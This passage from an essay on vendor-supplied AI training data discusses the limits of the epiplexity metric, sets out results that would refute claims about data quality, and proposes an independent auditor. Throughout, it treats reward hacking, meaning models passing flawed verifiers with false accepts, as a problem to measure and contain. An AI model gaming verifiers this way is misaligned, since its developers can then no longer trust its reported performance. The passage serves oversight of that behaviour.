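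An invented ledger could have the same fault. If the vendor's software numbers invoices by an intricate but meaningless rule, a model can learn a lot from the ledger without getting better at bookkeeping. A model can also learn the style of chatbot-written answers, which may be consistent, and the steps of recorded hacks that all follow the same sequence. Epiplexity doesn't distinguish these patterns from those of good accounting.

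Epiplexity is also hard to apply to RL. Calculating it requires a dataset to predict, but an environment produces data only when a model acts in it, and the calculation doesn't check whether the verifier's verdicts are right. *Minding the Data Quality Gap* suggests that such a metric could eventually cover environments and rubrics, but the experiments it cites don't test that. For now, epiplexity might help a buyer spot repetitive or random material in a set of written examples.

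### Results that would refute the thesis

Critics and vendors could agree in advance on what would count against each claim:

| Claim | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|
| Average quality is flat | Standardized defect rates and hackability against the fixed attacker both fall clearly over several deliveries |
| Net useful output grows more slowly than spending | The quality-adjusted price index stays level or falls |
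| Quality falls behind what stronger models need | The newest attacker hacks no larger a share of each new delivery, and the newest models still learn as much from it |
| RL magnifies the defects | False accepts don't grow during full-length runs on vendors' ordinary tasks |
| More data add to reward hacking | Runs that receive extra deliveries hack no more on a fixed set of new tasks than runs that don't |

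Three runs per group could show no difference in hacking even if a large one exists, so that result alone wouldn't refute the claim. The two sides would also have to agree on the smallest effect that matters. If they chose one percentage point, the results would refute the claim only if the whole margin of error around the measured effect lay below one point.

### Who has the data, and what an auditor could publish

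No one outside the industry could fill in that table today. Developers have the rollouts, the inspection records and the results of training with and without a batch. Vendors know what they paid for each task, how long reviewers spent on it and how many tasks they threw away. Hardly anyone has both sets of records for the same delivery.

Both sides have commercial reasons for secrecy, but they also have better ones. Contracts may promise exclusivity, publishing a task makes it useless as a test, and a published list of working hacks could end up in training data.

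An independent auditor could avoid most of these problems by publishing rates and keeping the tasks private. It could run its attacks on the developer's computers and take away only the counts. A yearly report might give false-accept rates, false-reject rates and hackability for each field, with margins of error, the names of the attackers and the number of attempts. It could combine results across vendors to avoid revealing a particular lab's plans. If several developers reported their spending and training results confidentially, the auditor could also publish the price index.

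*Minding the Data Quality Gap* favours a neutral company whose business depends on the credibility of its measurements. An auditor that depends on fees from the vendors it grades would have a reason to be lenient. A vendor asked for 1,355 tasks could prepare good ones for the audit, so the auditor should draw its sample from deliveries that customers have already received. Vendors that expect bad results will be the least willing to take part, so an average over volunteers would overstate the market's quality. The auditor should therefore report what share of the market it covered and which large vendors declined.
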